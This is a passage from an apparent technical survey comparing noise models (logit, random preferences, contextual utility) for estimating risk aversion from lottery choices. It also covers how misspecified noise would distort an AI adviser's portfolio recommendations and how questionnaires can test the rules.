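The random-preference model may have done worse partly because of how Wilcox specified it. The model estimates a scale for g₁ and g₂ from the first two sets of payoffs, but in the third set only their ratio matters, so the scale cancels. Wilcox points out that some of the estimated information therefore goes unused, and expects other random-preference models to have a similar disadvantage in this test. A model with CRRA utility and noise in ω might have done better.

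Other data favour random preferences. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 1998) compared random preferences, strong utility and a constant error rate in an experiment with two samples of 46 people, each of whom faced 90 pairs. The best-fitting model combined random preferences with rank-dependent utility and a tremble. As people gained experience, they trembled less and their choices came closer to expected utility.

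This doesn't contradict Wilcox's result, because each person saw only one set of three payoffs. Contextual and strong utility are equivalent in that case, so the experiment couldn't show any advantage of adjusting for the range. The repeated-choice experiment by Loomes and Sugden has the same limitation. Neither strong utility nor random preferences matched the number of dominated choices in that experiment, and a third model, which assumed the same error rate for every choice, generally performed poorly.

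Apesteguia and Ballester ranked the 253 participants in the Danish data by how often they chose the safer gamble, then fitted one ω and one λ to everyone and again to the most cautious groups.

| Participants | Logit ω | Logit λ | Random-preference ω | Random-preference λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Most cautious 50% | 1.03 | 4.6 | 1.23 | 2.8 |
| Most cautious 20% | 1.47 | 129 | 1.87 | 2.7 |

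The random-preference λ hardly changes, while the logit λ rises more than 400-fold. When Apesteguia and Ballester held each λ at its value for the whole sample, the logit estimate for the most cautious 20% fell to 0.71, but the random-preference estimate stayed close to its earlier value at 1.92. A learner that must use one λ for all its users would therefore do much better with random preferences on these questions. The advantage largely disappears if the learner can fit noise separately for each person, as Keffert and Schweizer's nearly equal fit counts for the two models showed.

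A better-fitting model doesn't always give a more believable risk attitude. Drichoutis and Lusk compared models on the choices of 84 Greek students, after excluding 16 who failed a comprehension check. Adjusting for the range improved the fit of every model they tried, and the model that predicted best out of sample included this adjustment. But the estimated CRRA coefficients ranged across models from −0.63, which is strongly risk seeking, to 0.69, which is considerably cautious. When they combined contextual noise with rank-dependent utility, the coefficient was close to zero and the weighting function implied that students ignored any chance below about 20%, so the caution appeared in the probability weighting instead of the utility function. They did not test random preferences.

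The logit formula has also done well when combined with other theories. In *Cumulative prospect theory functional menagerie*, Stott (2006) fitted 256 versions of prospect theory to experimental choices, and the best one used a logit choice function. The best noise rule seems to depend on the payoffs in the experiment and on the theory of preferences it is paired with. The case for contextual utility is strongest for predicting choices across different payoff ranges, while the case for random preferences is strongest for comparing people who share a λ.

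### Do more risk-averse people make fewer mistakes?

Anyone who is risk averse prefers a gamble to a mean-preserving spread of it. If stronger preferences lead to more reliable choices, people who are more risk averse should choose the original gamble more often.

Bruner (2016), in *Does decision error decrease with risk aversion?*, tested this with 106 people. Each person made twenty choices between a sure $5 and a gamble, to measure their risk aversion, and ten choices between two gambles with the same average payoff, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $18. In nine of these ten pairs, one gamble was safer than the other, and in the tenth they were identical. The order of the tasks varied randomly between people.

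About a third of the 79 people whom Bruner classified as risk averse chose the safer gamble every time, as did nearly half of the 33 most risk-averse people. This most risk-averse group also had a lower error rate than the less risk-averse group in every pair, and overall, risk aversion was significantly negatively correlated with errors. An earlier version of the paper reported that 76% of risk-averse people and 96% of very risk-averse people chose the safer gamble at least seven times out of ten.

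These results count against a model in which risk-averse people never take a mean-preserving spread, since most risk-averse people took one at least once. The results fit a random-preference model whose risk-aversion coefficient can fall below zero, because a higher central value makes a negative value less likely. They also fit contextual utility.

Bruner presents the results as evidence against the usual logit model, but that conclusion depends on how we write the utility function. Bruner's illustration uses the power version of CRRA, without the division by 1−ω. In that version, the utility gap for the pair above falls from 0.72 at ω = 0.5 to 0.47 at ω = 0.9. With the division, it rises from 1.4 to 4.7, so the logit rule predicts fewer mistakes by the more cautious person, as Bruner observed. The same is true of all nine pairs for coefficients between 0 and 1. Every gamble except one has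 a chance of paying $0, and under CRRA that outcome becomes extremely unattractive as ω approaches 1. An experiment in which every payoff was well above zero would test the logit rule better.

The correlation might also arise partly because careless people look less risk averse, even if risk aversion has no effect on mistakes. Someone who answered every question at random would choose the sure $5 about half the time, which would put them near the bottom of the risk-averse group. They would also make many mistakes in the choices between two gambles.

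Research on effort gives more direct evidence that the strength of a preference matters. In *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, Belzil and Jagelka (2025) used a large experimental dataset to study how people divide their attention between choices. They found that noise responds to the costs and benefits of effort on each choice. They estimate that ignoring this inattention biases the median person's estimated risk aversion by 50% for a fairly complex but common type of task.

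If people try harder when more is at stake, a random-preference model leaves out an important influence on their choices. Contextual utility may leave out part of it too, because it predicts no improvement when all payoffs rise together. The logit rule takes into account how bad a mistake is, but measures this in units of utility that aren't comparable between people with different coefficients. Of the rules discussed so far, noise on the compensating premium, which Keffert and Schweizer proposed, comes closest to using a sensible measure of strength of preference.

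### Fitting each rule to the others' choices

We can also measure each learner's error when a person follows one of the other rules. The simulated person faces four questions equally often. One is a choice between gamble x and a sure $2, and another is between gamble x and a sure $5. The other two are the same with all payoffs multiplied by ten. We generate the person's choices from each rule in turn, using the values of λ from the start of this section, and fit all three rules with both ω and λ free. The table gives the coefficient that each learner would approach with unlimited data.

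| True ω | Rule that generates the choices | Logit estimate | Random-preference estimate | Contextual estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Logit | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | Random preference | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | Contextual utility | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | Logit | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| 1.5 | Random preference | 1.15 | 1.50 | 2.09 |
| 1.5 | Contextual utility | 1.04 | 1.15 | 1.50 |

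For the person with ω = 0.5, the choice of rule hardly matters. Their coefficient lies between the indifference levels of the two kinds of question, 0.19 and 0.72, so they prefer the gamble to the smaller sure amount but not to the larger one. Any learner can infer from these choices roughly where they switch.

The person with ω = 1.5 prefers the sure amount in every question, so the learner has to use the noise rule to estimate how far they are from switching. The resulting errors are large enough to matter. This person values an even chance of $50 or $150 at about $80, but a learner that estimated ω at 1.04 would put the value at $86, and one that estimated 2.09 would put it at $74.

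The wrong estimates have different causes. The logit learner moves its estimate towards 1 when the person's reliability doesn't change with the stakes, as in the earlier examples of pooled stakes. A random-preference learner underestimates the very cautious person's coefficient because under its rule the chance of gambling falls faster with distance from the indifference level than under the other rules. A contextual learner overestimates that coefficient when the choices come from random preferences. In that case, the person rejects the gamble almost as firmly when the sure amount is $2 as when it is $5, and under contextual utility only someone with a much higher coefficient would do that.

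No rule is safest in every case. The contextual utility learner makes only small errors on choices that follow the logit rule, but it has the largest error in the table when people have random preferences. All three learners still rank the second person as more cautious than the first. The smallest estimated difference comes from the logit learner when contextual utility is true. It estimates 0.55 and 1.04 for the two people, which is half the actual difference between them.

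If people follow the logit rule, a learner that assumes random preferences loses little accuracy in estimating the risk attitudes of moderately cautious people. It estimates ω as 0.53 instead of 0.50 here, and Conte and Hey's simulation on the Danish questions found a similarly small error. It loses more accuracy when predicting choices. At ω = 0.5, the logit person chooses x over the sure $5 in 25% of cases at the original stakes and 3% at ten times the stakes, but the learner predicts 14% for both. With the very cautious person, the learner also gets the risk attitude wrong. That person's choices under the logit rule are close to random, and the learner fits them partly by adding noise and partly by estimating ω as 1.16 instead of 1.5.

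Real learners would also have limited data. The person with ω = 1.5 and random preferences takes x over the sure $5 less than once in a hundred choices, so estimating that rate at all well would take hundreds of answers. In simulations based on the Hey and Orme questions, Wilcox found that estimates from 100 choices per person, even with the correct model, explained barely 10% of the differences in how often people chose safely when the payoffs changed. Knowing the true choice probabilities would have explained 60–70%. Counting each person's earlier safe choices worked better than the estimates. The shortage of data worsened the random-preference estimates most. For a system that has seen only a hundred choices by one user, sampling error may therefore be a bigger problem than the wrong noise rule.

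## What do the errors do to decisions an AI system makes for someone?

On the Danish data, the logit rule gave a lower ω than random preferences did, at 0.66 against 0.75 for everyone and 1.47 against 1.87 for the most cautious 20%. In their 2015 working paper, Apesteguia and Ballester repeated the estimation on 10,000 resamples of the participants. The 95% interval for the gap was 0.065 to 0.134 for everyone and 0.23 to 0.61 for the most cautious group, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But it only measures how much the estimate depends on the noise rule, and either estimate could be the less accurate one.

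### From a risk attitude to a portfolio

Suppose an AI adviser divides a client's savings between stocks and a safe account. For a client with CRRA utility, putting a share s in stocks is worth about as much as a sure annual return of

r + s·e − ½·ω·s²·v,

where r is the safe interest rate, e is the expected excess return on stocks and v is the variance of their returns. More stocks raise the expected return in proportion to s, but the penalty for risk grows with s². The best share is therefore

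s = e / (ω·v),

a standard result that economists associate with Robert Merton. With an excess return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, v is 0.04 and the formula reduces to 1/ω. For the most cautious Danes, the logit estimate then puts about 68% in stocks, and the random-preference estimate about 53%.

This example is only illustrative. The formula assumes that expected returns and volatility never change, that prices don't jump, and that the client can rebalance continuously at no cost and has no wages, pension or house. The example also assumes that a coefficient estimated from bets of up to a few thousand kroner applies to someone's life savings, which is probably the most doubtful assumption.

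A 15-point difference in the share makes the client only slightly worse off, though it looks large. For a client whose true coefficient is 1.87, the next table shows how much better off they are than with only the safe account, expressed as an extra sure return per year. The last two rows use the estimate of 0.71 that the logit rule gives for this group when λ stays at its value for the whole sample.

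| Estimate the adviser uses | Share in stocks | Extra sure return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.87 (correct) | 53% | 1.07% |
| 1.47 (logit, λ fitted to the group) | 68% | 0.99% |
| 0.71 (logit, λ from the whole sample), no borrowing | 100% | 0.26% |
| 0.71 (logit, λ from the whole sample), borrowing allowed | 140% | −1.76% |

The logit estimate with a fitted λ costs the client about $80 a year on savings of $100,000. If the true coefficient were 1.47 and the adviser used 1.87, the loss would be about $60. Both are small because the loss grows with the square of the error in the share of savings held in stocks. With the shared λ, the client loses about $800 a year even if they can't borrow, which is three quarters of what stocks could have added. If they can borrow, the adviser's choice leaves them worse off than owning no stocks.

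For the whole sample, the formula gives stock shares of 151% and 133% under the two noise rules. An adviser that doesn't borrow would put everything in stocks under either one.

Other sources of error can be as large as the gap between the rules. The random-preference estimate of 1.87 has a standard error of 0.15. Changing the estimate by two standard errors in either direction gives shares from 46% to 63%. An expected excess return of 3% instead of 4% would lower the share from 53% to 40%.

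### Acting for one person, ranking people and predicting choices

An adviser acting for one client needs an accurate estimate of that client's ω, so the biases that shift this estimate do the most harm. For example, a logit learner that pools choices made at different stakes estimates ω too close to 1, and logit estimates have a ceiling for people who always choose the safe option. On a single set of similar questions, fitting λ for each person removes much of this error, and the noise models then largely agree.

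The error also has to be large enough to change the decision. Suppose the adviser can choose only between funds with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks. Under the portfolio formula, the 60% fund is best for anyone with a coefficient between about 1.33 and 2.22, so 1.47 and 1.87 both lead to that fund. An estimate of 0.71 leads to the 90% fund.

For a bank that sorts customers into risk bands, the customers' order matters more than their exact coefficients. Underestimating everyone's coefficient by the same proportion would do no harm if the bank set its bands to match. A shared λ is more damaging because it removes most of the differences between people's estimates. With the whole-sample λ, Apesteguia and Ballester's logit estimates for the most cautious half and the most cautious fifth were only 0.03 and 0.05 above the estimate for everyone. The logit rule still puts these groups in the right order,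 but with differences this small, sampling error could easily reverse the order of two individual customers.

To predict choices at new stakes, the learner needs a good estimate of ω and must also know how noise changes with the payoffs. We can see the effect by applying the fitted Danish models to a choice between an even chance of 3,850 or 100 kroner and an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600. Each group has its own ω and λ, and the percentages leave out trembles.

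| Chance of the riskier gamble | Original stakes | 10 times the stakes | 100 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, everyone | 16% | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| Logit, most cautious 20% | 0.002% | 2.5% | 22% |
| Random preference, everyone | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Random preference, most cautious 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At the original stakes, both rules predict that the cautious group gambles less than a typical participant. At 100 times the stakes, the logit rule predicts that the cautious group takes the riskier gamble in more than a fifth of cases and that a typical participant almost never does. The estimate of the logit λ for the cautious group is very imprecise (129, with a standard error of 118), but with double that value the rule would still predict that the group takes the riskier gamble 7% of the time at the highest stakes. A system that used this model to forecast how customers would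 react to a large investment loss could therefore wrongly predict that cautious customers would take more risk than typical ones.

Saving also depends on patience, and the choice of noise rule made little difference to estimates of it. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated the yearly discount rate, which is the extra return people require for waiting, at 27% with logit noise and 26% with random preferences, and the interval for the difference included zero. The logit rule also has a turning point for patience, a discount rate above which it predicts that more impatient people are more likely to wait. In these questions, the turning point was never below 425% a year, far beyond any plausible discount rate.

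But the payments were at most 25 months away. In one question, participants chose between 3,000 kroner in one month and 3,313 kroner two years later. If the earlier payment were five years away, the turning point would be 24%, and at twenty years it would be about 10%. A system that used this rule to learn about pension choices could therefore misjudge people's patience as well as their attitude to risk.

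### When careless people look cautious

Some groups make more mistakes than others, and a learner can misread this as a difference in risk attitude. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, showed that the direction of this misreading depends on the questions asked. They gave a large sample of Danish adults two lists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. The riskier gamble's top prize rose from one question to the next, so a consistent person would start with the safer gamble and switch at some point.

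Suppose someone would choose the safer gamble k times out of ten if they made no mistakes, but on each question there is a chance e that they pick at random. Their expected number of safe choices is

k·(1 − e/2) + (10 − k)·e/2 = k + e·(5 − k).

Mistakes therefore move the count towards five, which makes people look more cautious when k is below five and less cautious when k is above five. The table applies this to a person with ω = 0.3 and then lists the correlations that Andersson and colleagues found.

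| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble (even chances) | 30 or 50 kroner | 25 or 45 kroner |
| Top prize of the riskier gamble | 60 to 220 kroner | 40 to 215 kroner |
| Safe choices with no mistakes | 3 | 7 |
| Expected safe choices when guessing half the time | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation between test score and safe choices | −0.07 | +0.11 |

The test had 20 puzzles in which participants completed a pattern of symbols. People with higher scores made fewer safe choices on list A but more on list B. If ability were related to risk aversion itself, we would expect the correlation to have the same sign on both lists. The signs also differed among the 905 people who met the researchers' criteria on both lists, with correlations of −0.12 on list A and +0.08 on list B. All of these correlations are weak but statistically significant, and they fit the explanation that lower scorers make more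 mistakes.

People with low test scores are less likely to own stocks, and the right advice for them depends on why. If they dislike risk more, an adviser should respect that. If they find the questions or the products confusing, keeping them out of stocks might make them worse off. Andersson and colleagues argue that confusion explains their results better, so clearer products or financial education could help.

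Switching to random preferences doesn't remove the problem. In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2018), the same researchers fitted a random-preference model with a tremble to the 1,396 people who had completed both experiments. They first assumed everyone had the same noise and tremble, then let both vary with characteristics such as test score, age and education. The table shows the estimated change in ω for each extra puzzle solved.

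| Questions used | Same noise for everyone | Noise varies with characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| List A | −0.015 (significant) | −0.013 (significant) |
| List B | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Both lists | −0.009 (significant at the 10% level) | −0.007 (not significant) |

Andersson and colleagues conclude that test scores are related to noise and not to risk preferences. The evidence for the link with noise is strong, because each extra puzzle solved lowered the estimated chance of a careless reversal by about 0.9 percentage points. The evidence against any link with risk aversion is weaker, because allowing for different noise reduced the combined estimate by only a quarter and hardly changed the link on list A.

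In any case, the link is small. On the last combined estimate, solving three more puzzles goes with a coefficient only about 0.02 lower. The system can misjudge the coefficient of a person who guesses half the time by more than that. With ω = 0.3, their four safe choices on list A would suggest a coefficient between about 0.31 and 0.44. Such errors don't average out if the same groups are always the careless ones and the system always asks the same questions. On the combined lists, for example, a 70-year-old's estimated chance of a careless reversal was about 10 percentage points higher than a 30-year-old's.

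### How far a wrong model of people can mislead a learner

Research on reward learning has examined the same question more generally, though mostly in navigation and driving, not lotteries. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and measured how well a learner could infer what they wanted. The biases included short-sightedness, too much optimism or pessimism, and an inflated sense of control over chance events.

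In the main experiment, the learner started with equal weight on each of 64 possible reward functions and updated the weights as it watched the simulated person act. Chan and colleagues scored it by the negative logarithm of the weight it put on the true reward function, so lower scores are better. A learner that ignores the behaviour scores log 64, or about 4.2. One that becomes confident in a wrong reward function and leaves only 0.1% of the weight on the true one scores 6.9.

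When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality but the person had a systematic bias, the result could be worse than making no inference. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The learner assumes they saw both, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

A model with the right type of bias often did much better than the Boltzmann model, even when it assumed the wrong strength of bias. For short-sightedness, a model that assumed a different form of the bias also beat the Boltzmann model. This is encouraging for risk attitudes, where a learner may know roughly how noise varies with stakes but not the exact formula. But the comparison is loose, because these simulated people plan badly, while someone choosing between gambles under random preferences still maximises expected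 utility at each moment. In that case, a logit learner assumes the right family of utility functions and is wrong only about the noise, which is probably a milder mistake.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice.

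The encouraging result puts a limit on the error. For a single unknown parameter such as ω, it is

average of (estimated ω − true ω)² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's choice probabilities are from the true ones. As the model improves, D falls towards zero and so does the largest possible error. The constant c measures how sharply the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards as the parameter changes. The result requires c to be above zero everywhere.

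Intuitively, Hong and colleagues explain, the condition means that if raising the parameter has made an option less preferred, raising it further must not make the option more preferred again. The logit rule with CRRA utility breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. For example, at λ = 1, the chance of choosing gamble x (a 10% chance of $60, otherwise $1) over a sure $5 falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises. A random-preference model with a fixed λ meets the condition if every question involves a real trade-off and ω stays within a limited range.

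Suppose a person has ω = 0.75 and chooses the gamble x two percentage points more often than the learner's model predicts for that coefficient. Under the logit rule, the model predicts 22% and the person chooses x 24% of the time, so the learner estimates ω at about 0.52 or 1.10, an error of 0.23 or 0.35. The error is this large because the logit probability hardly changes with ω near its turning point, so it takes a large change in ω to account for the two-point difference. Under random preferences with λ = 3.6, the model predicts about 12%, and a two-point difference moves the estimate by only 0.05.

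Hong and colleagues' experiments mostly support the optimistic view. In grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. Ten people also played the landing game, and they tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate them. As the learner's model moved from near-optimal play towards this imitation, its estimate of where the people were trying to land steadily improved. But Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the guarantee when its condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

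Even a small error in the learned reward can cause great harm when a system acts on it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify small disagreements about what a person wants, so we can't put a general limit on the harm without knowing where the system will act. In the portfolio example, the harm is mild if the adviser can't borrow, because the share in stocks can't go above 100%. If the adviser can borrow, the same wrong estimate is much more costly.

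*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person considered. In one example, a shopper can't properly judge a cheaper product and buys one with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like the packaging. An adviser might likewise infer that a client is cautious because they left their money in a savings account, when they had never heard of the alternative. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is, by their true reward, the worst of the options the learner assumes they considered, and the learner updates towards the opposite of what they want. Some errors about the options do much less harm, so the paper suggests that designers could deliberately err in the safer direction.

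Avoiding assumptions about mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning to act well. If we assume only that they do nearly as well as the best strategy over time, we can learn from their behaviour which action they prefer in each situation, but nothing general about how they value the others. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, we can estimate the full reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error. The estimated strength of a preference therefore comes partly from the noise assumption, and an adviser needs that estimate to weigh a higher average return against more risk.

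None of these reward-learning studies tested the logit rule on people's choices between lotteries, and there appears to be no published test of how the rule affects the risk attitudes a deployed AI system learns. By August 2026, many papers had cited Apesteguia and Ballester, but none had a title that clearly described such a test. The closest is a 2026 thesis by Henk Keffert at Tilburg University, whose title mentions both robo-advising and risk preferences. Chen and Liu connected logit-based estimates to a portfolio, but their investor was simulated. There is evidence from real people that the noise rule changes estimates, but the size of the harm to clients has been calculated, not measured.

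## Which questions and checks protect a learner from the wrong noise model?

A learner that chooses its own questions can avoid much of the problem by moving them toward the person's indifference point, where the choice of noise rule hardly matters. A few extra questions can then test which rule fits the person's inconsistencies.

### Offering a sure amount against a gamble

A higher ω lowers the value of a gamble but not of a sure amount. When both options are gambles, both lose value, and the gap between their values can widen or narrow. The table shows whether, with CRRA utility and a fixed λ, a higher ω always lowers the chance of taking the riskier option. In the last column, the safer gamble's prizes lie between those of the riskier gamble.

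| Noise rule | Two-prize gamble or a sure amount | Gamble with more prizes or a sure amount | Two two-prize gambles with the same chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit on expected utility | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Noise on certainty equivalents | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Noise on the compensating premium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contextual utility | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Random preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

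Contextual utility works reliably only for gambles with two prizes. For example, consider a choice between a sure $50 and a gamble with a 50% chance of $100, a 49% chance of $20 and a 1% chance of $1. With λ = 13.5, the rule predicts that people gamble 40% of the time at ω = 1 and 46% of the time at ω = 3, even though a higher ω means more risk aversion.

Keffert and Schweizer use a thought experiment to argue for asking people to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. In their imagined universe, everyone has CRRA preferences and makes small errors when comparing certainty equivalents. Researchers there would be wrong to adopt a different noise model just because its predictions are better behaved. They should keep the true model and stop asking people to choose between two gambles.

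Using sure amounts does not fix the logit rule on expected utility, because the rule already fails on the choice between gamble x (a 10% chance of $60, otherwise $1) and a sure $5. A learner that uses this rule needs the other checks below.

### Bounds that come from the questions

Offering several sure amounts against the same gamble gives a list of indifference levels:

| Sure amount offered against x | Indifference level |
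|---|---|
| $10 | −0.26 |
| $5 | 0.19 |
| $3 | 0.46 |
| $2 | 0.72 |
| $1.50 | 1.01 |
| $1.20 | 1.50 |

CRRA utility alone implies that someone who chooses the sure amount when it is $3 or more, and the gamble when it is $2 or less, has an ω between 0.46 and 0.72.

If the person is inconsistent, the learner can repeat each question and use the majority answer. Under the logit rule, contextual utility and both kinds of noise in money, a person chooses their preferred option more than half the time. Under random preferences with symmetric noise in ω, the majority answer shows whether the central coefficient is above or below the indifference level. A tremble brings the frequencies closer to 50% but doesn't reverse the majority. The bounds therefore hold under all of these rules, apart from sampling error. If someone chooses their preferred option 75% of the time, the majority of five answers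 is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of nine about 5%.

Suppose another person takes the sure amount every time, even at $1.20. Their ω must be above 1.50, which is all we can learn from these questions. A logit learner with λ fixed at 1 estimates ω at about 1.3, which contradicts every answer to the last question. Comparing the estimate with that bound would catch the error, and fitting λ along with ω would avoid it.

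The list should therefore cover the coefficients that matter for the decision. Gamble x works poorly for cautious people because its certainty equivalent quickly approaches $1 as risk aversion rises. An even chance of $50 or $150 works better for them. Against this gamble, a sure $75 has an indifference level of 2, $67 about 3 and $59 about 5.

In the Danish data, participants who answered only 24 questions faced a narrower range of indifference levels than the others. For one group, the highest level was 1.16 instead of 2.21, so any distinction between a coefficient of 1.3 and one of 3 had to come from the noise model and the utility formula. Keffert and Schweizer also found 14 people whose answers fit CRRA utility perfectly, but only with a coefficient beyond the end of their list, and 12 of the 14 were on the cautious side. An accurate report would give one bound for each of these people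 and no point estimate.

### A short questionnaire that tests the rules

The questionnaire below tests all three main rules. The percentages are the predicted chances that a person with ω = 0.5 takes the first option. They use the values of λ that make the rules agree on the first question (1 for logit, 3.6 for random preference and 13.5 for contextual utility).

| Question | Logit | Random preference | Contextual utility | What the answers can reject |
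|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x or $5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | Nothing, but they help to set λ |
| 2. x or $2.80 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Nothing, but they locate ω |
| 3. $10 or $11 | 42% | 0% | Almost 0% | Logit, if mistakes are rare |
| 4. Question 1 with all payoffs times ten | 3% | 25% | 25% | Logit, if the rate stays the same; the others, if it falls sharply |
| 5. Question 2 with all payoffs times ten | 50% | 50% | 50% | CRRA utility, if the rate changes |
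| 6. An even chance of $99 or $101, or $100 | 50% | 14% | 50% | Random preference, if choices are close to even |
| 7. Question 1, but with a 10% chance that both options pay $1,000 instead | 27% | 25% | 44% | Contextual utility, if the rate barely changes |

Question 3 measures trembles. The learner should use its answers only to estimate the tremble rate, because in an ordinary logit likelihood they would distort the other estimates. A handful of such questions provides little information about one person. Someone who errs on 4% of them has an 82% chance of getting five out of five right, and a 44% chance of getting twenty out of twenty.

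Question 4 tests whether the same λ holds at different stakes. If each question comes up 20 times, a person who follows the logit rule has an 89% chance of gambling at most once at the higher stakes, compared with about 3% for the other two rules. The test doesn't work for someone with ω = 1, because the logit rule then also predicts no change. If the test shows that λ varies with the stakes, a learner can keep the logit formula and fit a separate λ to each group of stakes, as Conte and Hey suggest.

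A change in question 4 could also mean that the person's risk attitude depends on the stakes. Question 5 helps distinguish these explanations. With CRRA utility, someone who is indifferent at the original stakes stays indifferent at ten times the stakes, regardless of the noise.

The $1,000 prize in question 7 is the same for both options, so it only widens the range of prizes and shouldn't affect which option an expected-utility maximiser prefers. But people might ignore a prize that both options share, and a learner would then reject contextual utility too readily. This question also needs more answers than question 4, roughly 45 to distinguish 44% from 25% reliably.

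Asking all seven questions 20 times takes 140 choices, which is too many for most users. A developer could instead ask many users each question once or twice and compare how often they gamble overall in questions 1 and 4. If everyone has CRRA utility and follows random preferences or contextual utility, these rates are equal however much people differ. Under the logit rule, they would be equal only if the people who gamble less at high stakes happened to offset those who gamble more. The developer should shuffle the questions, since people's choices can drift over a long session.

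### The risk in choosing the most informative questions

An adaptive learner uses each answer to decide what to ask next, which can save many questions. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to the risk envelopes that Singh and colleagues infer from driving. Many actions rule out no new envelopes, so Chen and colleagues made the learner favour situations likely to cut the remaining set from an unexplored direction. The learner then converged faster and more steadily. But their method assumes every action is optimal, so a single mistake could permanently rule out the true envelope.

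Bayesian adaptive design allows for mistakes in a person's answers. For each possible question, the learner calculates how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty on average, then asks the question with the largest expected reduction. The calculation uses the learner's model of the person, so if that model is wrong, the learner may choose questions that are less informative than it calculated.

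Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested this on simulated choices between gambles. They generated 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and the simulated person could accept a gamble or take nothing. The learner assumed that a gamble with a chance p of gaining G and otherwise losing L has the value

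V = p·G^α − (1 − p)·L^α,

where L is the size of the loss. It estimated only α and assumed logit noise with λ = 1. In one condition, people did follow this formula. In another, they followed cumulative prospect theory, which also distorts the probabilities and gives losses extra weight. Each condition had 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions, and Sloman and colleagues scored the learner on how well it predicted choices for all 200 gambles.

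When the assumed model was right, adaptive questions led to good predictions sooner than random ones, though both methods ended up about equally accurate. When people followed prospect theory instead, the adaptive learner made systematically worse predictions than the one that asked at random. Sloman and colleagues call this active learning bias. The bias was generally larger when the assumed model was further from the truth, but this relationship was weaker than in their simpler simulations with regression models.

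They then repeated the prospect-theory condition with a learner that assumed λ = 0.1 while the true value stayed at 1. Assuming this extra noise reduced the bias. In the regression simulations, the protection came almost entirely from the learner making less confident predictions. A learner that assumed more noise chose slightly different questions, but it did nearly as well when they made it use the questions chosen under the original noise assumption.

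This protection slows learning. In an earlier example, a learner gave equal weight to ω = 0 and ω = 0.5, and seeing one choice of $5 over x raised the weight on 0.5 to 85%. With λ = 0.1, the same choice would raise it only to 54%. A λ that is too low can also bias the estimate of ω. Sloman and colleagues scored predictions, not estimated coefficients, so their results don't measure this bias. Their learner also had a fixed λ, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the learner fits λ.

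In the simulation, the learner had the wrong theory of preferences but the right noise rule. A wrong noise rule can also mislead an adaptive learner. With the same two candidates, ω = 0 and ω = 0.5, one bit of information would identify the right one. A logit learner with λ = 1 expects 0.31 bits from a choice between x and $5, but 0.91 bits from the same choice at ten times the stakes. It would therefore keep raising the stakes, and the logit rule's predictions are least believable when stakes are high. Under random preferences or contextual utility, the two choices are equally informative.

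Sloman and colleagues recommend testing the model for misspecification and mixing in some exploratory questions. A simple version for risk attitudes would be to limit the stakes, ask some randomly chosen questions and keep their answers out of the fitting. If the learner predicts those answers much worse than the answers to questions it chose itself, its model is probably wrong.

### Averaging over rules and reporting a range

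A learner that can't tell which noise rule is right can use several. In Bayesian model averaging, it fits each rule separately, weights each by its prior probability times how well it predicted the data, and combines the resulting distributions for ω. Keffert and Schweizer's results give some support to including several rules, since no single rule was the best fit for most of the Danish participants.

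In the earlier exercise, where each rule was fitted to the others' choices, the largest error for the person with ω = 1.5 was 0.46 for the logit learner, 0.35 for the random-preference learner and 0.59 for the contextual learner. A plain average of the three estimates is never off by more than 0.27. But the average is never exactly right, whereas each rule is right when its own assumption holds.

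With more data, the weights would normally concentrate on the best-fitting rule, but this helps only if one of the rules is close to the truth. The average also mixes a fixed coefficient with the centre of a varying one, and it still needs a suitable prior on λ.

Reporting a range avoids choosing weights. Chen and Liu describe a line of research that keeps every utility function compatible with a person's answers, then picks the decision that does best under the least favourable one. This approach usually assumes consistent answers, so a single mistaken answer can exclude the person's true utility function. The learner would need to repeat questions before relying on any answer.

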